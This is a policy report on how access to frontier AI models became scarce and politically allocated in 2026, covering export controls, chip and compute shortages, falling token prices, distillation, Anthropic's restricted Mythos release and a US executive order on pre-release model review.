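# Scarce and politically allocated access to frontier AI: the evidence and the policy remedies

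## How access to frontier AI is supplied and who can cut it off

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and nearly all their customers use them over the internet without holding a copy. Until recently, customers in most countries needed little more than a credit card to get access. Then in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president responded by publicly warning that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

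How customers get access to frontier AI is the first thing that determines whether that access is becoming scarce and whether governments are starting to decide who gets it.

### One request, link by link

Suppose an insurer in Copenhagen uses a claims-handling program built on an American model, and an employee asks it to summarise a claim. The program's maker passes the text to the model developer's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model. The developer's system checks the account, screens the request for misuse and forwards it to a data centre, often one that a cloud company runs. There a group of specialised chips applies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to the text. The chips produce the summary one token at a time, and the employee receives it within seconds. Tokens are the small units of text by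 which developers measure and price use.

The program's maker can close the insurer's account the same day, but this is the least worrying way to lose access, because the insurer can usually find another program built on the same model.

A refusal by the developer is more serious and can come just as fast. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours of receiving the June letter, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A developer can also refuse for its own reasons. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) raises the possibility of technology companies cutting weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

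Frontier AI developers usually rent their compute, meaning the chips and the data centres and power that run them. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cloud company could in principle suspend a developer as quickly as a developer can suspend a customer. The developer would then have to find equivalent chips elsewhere, while the think tank CNAS (2026) judges that chip production is limiting how fast anyone can add compute.

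The government of the country where the data centre is located also has a claim over what happens inside it. The country where the operator has its headquarters may have a claim too, because states can assert jurisdiction over their own companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Control also depends on enforcement power, existing international agreements and whether the company cooperates, so the speed of a cut-off at this link varies a good deal from country to country.

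Blocking the supply of chips is the slowest way to cut off access to frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American designer Nvidia's share of total AI compute at over 60% and finds that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* explains. A government that blocks chip shipments therefore has great leverage over what a country can build next year, but much less over the AI it uses today, because chips already in place generally go on working.

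The last means of control is the model's weights, which developers of the leading American models keep on servers they control. This makes all the earlier refusals effective. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without permission, which is why open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are attractive.

### Why one more user costs more than one more copy

Frontier AI has few suppliers because training, the long process in which a model learns from data, is so expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite leading-edge costs growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Even these suppliers can run short of capacity for inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests.

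A word processor costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to supply to each additional customer, because it runs on the customer's own computer. Trained AI models resemble it in one respect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes them as non-rivalrous goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. The chips that run them have limited capacity, so a chip processing an insurer's claim has less left for a hospital's query. A customer of a hosted model is therefore buying chip time as much as software, and has to buy it again with every request.

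Epoch AI has an index that estimates how many requests a given chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, describes the test case as an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The chip holds 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and processes about 1,000 new tokens for each request, so memory size and data transfer speed matter as well as computing speed. By this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, but when Epoch AI checked the estimate against a real model, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

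Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which models attempted a simulated attack on a company network. One full attempt cost about £65. That is cheap compared with a human team, but a thousand attempts cost roughly a thousand times as much, whereas a software publisher faces no such bill for a thousand extra downloads.

### Scarcity, political allocation and how to tell them apart

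Access is scarce when demand exceeds supply at the going price, or when someone who could supply it withholds it. The signs of excess demand are waiting lists, usage caps and slow service. Suppliers can withhold access even when chips are idle. A high price alone does not make access scarce if everyone who pays it gets access.

Political allocation means deciding who may use a model by nationality, alliance or government approval instead of by willingness to pay. It usually involves a government, though a company that cut off a whole country over a tax dispute would also be allocating access politically.

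A useful way to classify a refusal of access is by what would reverse it. If the customer could get access by paying more or waiting a few weeks, the cause is market rationing. If the developer is free to agree but considers the model too dangerous for general release, or wants to know more about the customer, the cause is a safety restriction, which better safeguards or an identity check might lift. If the developer is willing to serve the customer but needs an official's permission, the government has made the decision, even if the public announcement describes it differently.

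The test gets harder to apply when officials ask instead of ordering. In June 2026 the White House set up a review of new models before their release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review, because it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that holds a model back under such a scheme has formally made its own choice. The test depends on whether it would have made the same choice without the request, and outsiders can rarely establish that, though published criteria, a price list or a leaked letter may help.

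Chip shortages, a developer's caution and government decisions can also restrict access at the same time. For example, a developer with too few chips might launch a model it considers hazardous, limit it to customers it has vetted, and let officials remove names from the list. A bank that fails to get access may have been outbid, excluded by the developer as a precaution, or removed by officials, and eliminating any one of these obstacles might still leave it without access. More data centres would help the bank only if the chip shortage was what kept it out.

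### How an export control works

An export control legally requires suppliers to get a government licence before providing an item or service to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for civilian goods with military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority, and the Export Administration Regulations set out the rules.

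Export licensing ordinarily starts from a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. An exporter checks that number against the destination, the buyer and the intended use to see whether it needs a licence. Some controls depend on what the exporter knows. For instance, BIS has told chip exporters that they may need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they know someone will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country.

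US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States requires a licence whenever sending it to that person's home country would. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement without first publishing a rule, by writing to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China and does not make them public.

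For years, US export controls generally did not apply when a foreign customer, such as an insurer in Copenhagen, used computing capacity remotely, because they covered the transfer of goods, software or technology. When a cloud-computing company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether renting out computing capacity fell under the rules, BIS (2009) replied that it did not, since the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider also did not have to ask its customers' nationality. Sending a user controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would still be an export, and a provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. A further opinion in 2014 applied the same reasoning to hosted software. As the lawyer DeButts (2014) summarised it, a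 customer who runs a program on the provider's server without downloading it has received no export, so no licence is required.

A request to a hosted model looks much the same in law, since the user sends a question and receives text while the weights stay where they are. Congress seems to have read the law this way. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill had still not become law by late November, when *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described it as having passed the House.

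In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Even a valid control on weights would not have covered ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Commerce might argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory also fits poorly, because answers a model has not yet generated are only potentially accessible, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The June 2026 order, which by Anthropic's account covered any foreign access to the running models, therefore went well beyond settled practice.

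The government has since extended its chip rules. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule on overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these data centres. The rule took effect three days after its release. Kasanmascheff adds that it can also cover chips already on site if the operator starts using them to serve a Chinese company on that scale. The government can therefore restrict access through chips faster than before, but the rule targets rented computing power and would not by itself stop the Danish insurer's request.

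### Where the compute is

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" because their companies make the most capable models. They call all other countries "dependent states", though some are more dependent than others. Many dependent states are middle powers, which have significant economic or diplomatic influence but don't control a frontier developer. Segal's examples of middle powers include India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

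Of the two producers, the United States has far more AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, largely from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

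The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. Among older sources, IAPS gives the United States a 75% share, China 15% and the European Union 5%, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the United States and China together at about 90%. The IAPS figures count supercomputing capacity and the newer ones count chips, so the difference between them is weak evidence that China's share has declined.

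Location is also a poor guide to who benefits from a data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of these machines remotely, so a Danish insurer can depend on a data centre in Virginia. Location does not determine who controls a data centre either. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the share by value was 56%. These numbers are rough because the team stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total value. Still, a government that builds at home and hires an American operator gains a legal claim over the site, but the US government keeps its claim too.

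## The forecast of scarcity, tested against data on compute

In May 2026, a month before the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, the policy writer Anton Leicht forecast in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon become scarce and selective. Anthropic had just offered Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to a short list of American companies, and OpenAI had limited access to its own cybersecurity model in much the same way. Leicht saw both decisions as early signs of a lasting change, which he attributed to security concerns, limited compute and the US government's growing involvement.

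### Leicht's three constraints

The security constraint arises from the risks of misuse and theft. A developer whose new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons has good reason to give it to defenders first, then to customers it has checked, and to the public only once better models exist. A developer may also hesitate to put its model's weights in the many countries outside the United States that have barely begun to secure their data centres.

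Leicht argues that limited compute makes serving a frontier model "a zero-sum game". A developer short of chips can serve a new customer in Lisbon only by giving someone else less. The new customer also brings legal and compliance costs, so its willingness to buy gives it little bargaining power.

The third constraint is political. Officials who gain a say over model releases for security reasons may later use it for other purposes. Leicht points to the Trump administration's habit of bundling its demands, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade.

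Each constraint makes the others worse. Dangerous capabilities give officials a reason to supervise releases, and supervision gives them something to bargain with. During a chip shortage, a developer loses less by complying, since it can sell the same tokens at home. Leicht imagines American firms getting first claim on American tokens, by analogy with the GAIN Act, a proposal to give US buyers first refusal on US chips.

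The result would be a queue, with national-security agencies getting a new model first, then trusted defenders, then companies that had passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, often through a chatbot or coding tool with tight limits, and by then the next model would already be going to those ahead of them. Leicht is forecasting delay and quotas more than permanent exclusion. The forecast doesn't need all three constraints to hold, because security or politics could keep the queue in place even if chips became plentiful.

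### The case for abundance

The rival view, which Leicht says is common outside San Francisco, is that competition and eager investors will soon make AI tokens abundant. The success of countries and companies would then depend on how well they used AI, and a merely good model would be enough for most purposes.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware cuts the cost of running a model by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and better algorithms by a further factor of about three. Together they make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, a workload that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if frontier capabilities stopped advancing.

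Market prices have fallen faster still. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, revised in March 2026, measured the trend by working out what it cost to run each model through a whole test. They multiplied the tokens a model used by the lowest price that any provider charged. Then they fitted an equation of the form

log(cost) = a + b × score + c × time,

with the score on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the speed at which cost changes among models with the same score. For the models that offered the best value at the time, cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

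Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The estimate is most reliable for science and mathematics questions. For software engineering they had only 21 price points, and when they included models that were never the best value, the measured decline in costs was only a little more than half as fast.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) arrives at the same range, which it calls very rough. In its example, an OpenAI model in April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI says the fall might slow because models may need a minimum size to be generally capable, and because benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models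 trained to imitate larger ones. As of November 2026 prices were still falling. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, finds a falling price per token at any given level of intelligence but gives no new rate.

### Why the newest models cost more anyway

In contrast to the first trend, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever models were at the frontier rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

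The two trends are compatible because the cost of a job is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price per token halves but a new model takes on a harder job that needs ten times as many tokens, the bill rises fivefold. Some apparent technical progress is therefore extra spending. On a test of advanced science questions, Gundlach and colleagues link about half of the improvement over time to higher running costs.

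The 2026 models fit this pattern. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long command-line tasks. The cost per solved task, at list prices, ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of that gap comes from task difficulty, since hy4 solved fewer tasks, presumably the easier ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol, another strong OpenAI model, cost about a sixth as much to run as GPT-6 Astra, so the last step up in ability was expensive.

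Leicht is right that falling costs do not rule out scarcity. As costs fall, the abilities of Mythos will soon be cheap, but its successor may well cost more than Mythos did. Although a higher price is not itself scarcity, each frontier user now occupies more chips for longer, which makes a shortage more likely.

### Eight or sixteen months behind

How much a late buyer loses depends on how far the frontier moves during the delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) calculates that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. At that rate, it doubles almost twice in eight months and almost four times in 16 months.

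The table applies that rate to a hypothetical frontier model that can manage 16-hour tasks. The last column applies the five-to-tenfold yearly fall in cost to a job that cost $100 when only the newest model could do it.

| Months behind the frontier | Longest task completed half the time | Cost of the older $100 job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | $100 |
| 8 | about 4 hours 20 minutes | $22 to $34 |
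| 16 | about 1 hour 10 minutes | $5 to $12 |

These figures are rough. Given the statistical uncertainty in the doubling time, the eight-month gap could be threefold to fivefold, and the 16-month gap ninefold to 27-fold. METR's series also doesn't include the models released in September 2026.

A buyer could face either delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a buyer who relies on open weights is already close to the eight-month row. Models small enough for a single consumer graphics card trailed by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. US policy could make the 16-month row relevant. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against copying could give the United States and its allies a lead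 of 12 to 24 months over China. A middle power that depended on Chinese open-weight models would then fall behind by about as much.

The delay matters little for many uses. The Copenhagen insurer needs accurate summaries of claims, and once a model writes them well, a better one adds almost nothing. The insurer might even prefer to wait, since a good enough model keeps getting cheaper.

Security is different because a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes went to everyone who uses Firefox, including people in countries with no access to Mythos, so for widely used software it may be enough for the maker to have the model early. But a bank has no outside maker to fix the programs it wrote itself. If the bank were eight months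 behind the frontier and open-weight models only six or seven, criminals could download better tools than the bank was using.

Direct competition falls somewhere between the two. Two software companies bidding for the same contract each need to outdo the other, but a better model doesn't always produce much better work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research and engineering tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at about $90 a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 at $33. A company limited to GLM-5.2 would have lost little on these tasks. It might lose more on unfamiliar work if, as Epoch AI suspects, benchmarks overstate the abilities of some of the cheaper models.

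### The shortage of early 2026

Chip rental prices offer a direct check on whether compute was short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers to track the price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Few people in the market had expected this, because old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that the software vendor Cast AI predicted a sharp fall in prices.

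By March, cloud companies had also run out of short-term capacity on every type of chip. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis approached for as few as 64 H100 or H200 chips had none to offer, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges some rentals, so it gains from interest in the market, but the AI developers' own behaviour also suggests a shortage.

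Traffic through OpenAI's API grew from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October 2025 and late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora partly to free chips for other products. Anthropic cut subscribers' usage limits during weekday peak hours. Its API was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99% uptime that business customers usually expect, it would have been down for 13 minutes.

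Other companies tightened their terms. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) lists new caps on GitHub's coding assistant, daily and weekly quotas at the coding company Windsurf, and OpenAI's switch from flat fees to per-token charges for business users of its coding tool. Some customers then had to ration their own use. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026).

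In May, Anthropic got more chips quickly by leasing all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee that Elon Musk's AI company had built for itself, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour usage limit in its coding tool, stopped reducing limits at peak hours, and raised the entry-level API limit for its strongest generally available models from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute. This is strong evidence that the limits had been market rationing, since more chips were enough for Anthropic to relax them.

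Even rich companies had to seek computing capacity from other technology companies. Anthropic asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided against it for the time being, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. In June, Google agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google*. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour. Google agreed to this even though it designs its own AI chips and owns one of the world's largest fleets of data centres.

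The shortage had not ended by September, at least in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who wanted H100 servers for three months and offered 100,000 yuan a month for each, well above the highest market rate of 87,000. Nobody had any to rent, even at that price.

### Training competes with customers

A developer can serve customers only with the chips it doesn't need for training and research. Developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips, but some of their decisions show the trade-off. In December 2026 Musk publicly appealed for Nvidia GB300 chips to run his company's model, Grok, so that the unrented part of Colossus 2, the company's newer supercomputer, could be used mainly for training. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that he wanted only machines that were already running.

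Training models and serving customers don't always require the same equipment. Colossus 1 became available to Anthropic partly because its mix of chip types made it hard to train Grok there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic could still use it to serve customers. But SemiAnalysis finds that the largest models run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while older H100 chips remain good value for training. So the chips freed when a developer finishes a training run may not be the ones best suited to serving its customers.

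This suggests that customers compete with a developer's own training as well as with one another. A developer could relieve a shortage by training less, but it usually has strong reasons not to, since its next model depends on that training. Even Google's researchers compete for chips. Hindustan Times reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after Google cut his team's share of chips.

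### What limits the supply

Money alone can't add chips quickly, because several parts of the supply chain are at capacity at once. An essay by Elly Rostoum for the think tank CEPA lists chip factories, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, power generation and grid connections. Packaging joins a processor to its memory in a single unit, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when a factory has made enough processors.

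Rising memory prices were the most visible constraint on the supply of compute early in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in the cost of parts. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new installations, which reduced the supply of rented chips while demand was rising. Electricity was another constraint. The head of the cloud company Vultr told the Wall Street Journal in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

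Nvidia's biggest customers may also face limits in 2027. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* reports an analyst's estimate that the world will receive about 96,000 of Nvidia's next-generation racks, each with 72 chips, that year. SpaceX reportedly asked for 30,000 and may get 20,000. Neither company has confirmed these numbers.

Companies are nevertheless spending heavily on new capacity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Nearly seven gigawatts of data centres and more than $500 billion in spending over four years are planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt site costs close to $40 billion.

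This investment is increasing the supply of compute. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Algorithmic improvements also cut the compute needed for a given task to about a third each year, so each year's new chips could handle roughly seven times as much of today's work as the previous year's. For buyers satisfied with what AI can already do, this is a strong argument that access will be abundant.

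But demand at the frontier can grow even faster. OpenAI's API traffic grew by a factor of 2.5 in about five months, while chip sales take a year to grow that much. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), points out that the human population does not cap demand, since one person can start many AI agents. IAPS adds that developers have so far used more efficient algorithms to train larger models and serve more users, so efficiency has not left them with spare chips.

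### Falling rents and the fear of overbuilding

Chip rents kept rising into October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the price tracker Ornn, which put the increase since January at 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its newer B200. Meanwhile, investors were selling shares in AI companies because they doubted that so much spending would pay off.

In November, rents also began to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two of Nvidia's newest chips dropped 10% in a month, the first monthly fall it had seen for many contracts. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its short-term price for small groups of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reported in *AI算力市場變天？* (2026) that at one event for trading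 chip contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

Some AI companies had rented more computing capacity than they needed. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026) describes a well-known start-up that was reselling unused capacity despite monthly revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. It also cites two measures by which total spending on AI had stopped growing, partly because customers' use had not risen enough to offset cheaper tokens. If that continues, it would undercut the claim that demand always absorbs efficiency gains.

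There are reasons to be careful with the November figures. Ornn's price for the B200 had already fallen 31% in three weeks in June, from $6.11 to $4.22 an hour, and had apparently recovered by October. The discounts also started from a high level, so even a 35% cut after a 120% rise would leave a rent more than 40% above where it began the year. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

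The market may also have split between small and large groups of chips. Musk says that rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large groups with fast connections between them. He has large groups to rent out, so he has an interest in saying this. But World Journal also cites a TechCrunch analysis which suggests that the problem may be how chips are distributed, more than weak demand. A start-up's few hundred idle chips are little help to a developer that needs tens of thousands connected together.

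Anthropic's plans are unclear. SemiAnalysis reported that the company would not renew a lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, but Musk said Anthropic was likely to stay and might want another ten gigawatts. Anthropic's existing commitments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029. A company might give up older chips because it is short of money, has too few customers or is moving to better hardware, so a decision not to renew the lease would on its own be weak evidence of a surplus.

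The fall in share prices could make access easier or harder. If companies have built too much, customers will benefit from cheap capacity for years. If lenders pull back first, some planned data centres will never open and the shortage could return. There are signs that lenders are pulling back. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a commentator's newsletter, that bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave were yielding about 18% in late November. Nvidia had meanwhile cut its commitments to smaller cloud companies from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on those companies finding finance.

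The data therefore support Leicht's compute premise for most of 2026, when demand clearly exceeded developers' supply of chips, but not as a permanent condition. Serving a frontier model is close to zero-sum over a few weeks, when the number of chips is fixed, but much less so over a year or two. Whether 2027 brings a surplus or another shortage depends largely on how much AI agents are used and how willing lenders are to keep lending. The November figures are too recent to settle either question.

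### Distillation as a reason to restrict access

Developers would have a reason to turn customers away even if chips were plentiful, because a rival with an ordinary account can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This requires a great many tokens but not the original weights.

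The commercial motive comes from the cost of being first. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost one to three billion in late 2027. Leicht argues that a developer can't recover such sums if a follower such as China's DeepSeek copies the model within six months. Because any unknown customer might be collecting answers for a competitor, he expects stricter identity checks, lower default limits and conditions that depend on the customer's country.

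The security motive concerns who ends up with the copied abilities. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through talent, gaps in US chip controls and large-scale distillation. It adds that they often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove whatever safeguards the models had. Anthropic would profit from weaker competition, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of these developers' progress came from copying. But a developer can restrict access on suspicion alone, even if the damage turns out to be smaller than it fears.

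Distillation also helps make AI cheaper. Epoch AI cites it as a leading example of how small models come to match older, larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on advanced science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band, and they suggest distillation as a possible cause. A crackdown on distillation by outsiders would not stop prices from falling, because developers could still distil their own models, but it would give the original developer more control over when a cheap version appeared and who could buy it. The abundance view relies on competitors catching up quickly, and an effective crackdown would slow them down.

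Data on chips and prices can't show how far governments will use access as a bargaining tool. The order to Anthropic a month after Leicht's essay is more direct evidence that they will, and it had nothing to do with a shortage of chips. Political restrictions can even leave chips idle. CafeF reports that new US limits on shipping advanced chips and servers to some countries contributed to surplus capacity in certain markets late in 2026, while Musk was still appealing for machines he could rent immediately.

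## The record of 2026: who gained and lost access

A developer chose to impose the first major restriction of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

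Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A company outside the programme could not get access by offering more money, so this was a safety restriction rather than market rationing.

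*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of restricting access to AI models to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but a small group from a private online forum got in on the day the company announced the model, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

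### The White House objects to a longer list

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about security. Some also feared that the company lacked the computing power to serve the extra users without slowing the government's own work with the model.

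The evidence for the second reason is thin. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that there was an objection, but the worry about compute comes from one of the Journal's unnamed sources. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replies that "Compute is not a constraint". The usage caps and outages of the same spring cast a little doubt on that, though Anthropic could have reserved chips for 120 important customers while rationing its ordinary subscribers. If the Journal's source was right, officials were protecting the government's access to scarce chips. Leicht forecast this mixture of scarcity and politics a few weeks later.

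The objection only delayed the expansion. On June 2, about five weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many organisations as officials had opposed. It mentions several weeks of close work with the US government beforehand. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of the countries, which includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

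It isn't clear what changed the officials' minds. Anthropic had leased the Colossus 1 data centre in May, so compute was less of a worry. The new security requirements and better relations between the company and the White House may also have helped.

### Executive Order 14409

Also on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the terms. Federal agencies had 60 days to design the review, including classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give federal evaluators up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other "trusted partners".

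The developer does not have to wait the full month, and the government gets no veto. A clause quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* rules out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), after lobbying, the White House reportedly cut the review period from 90 days.

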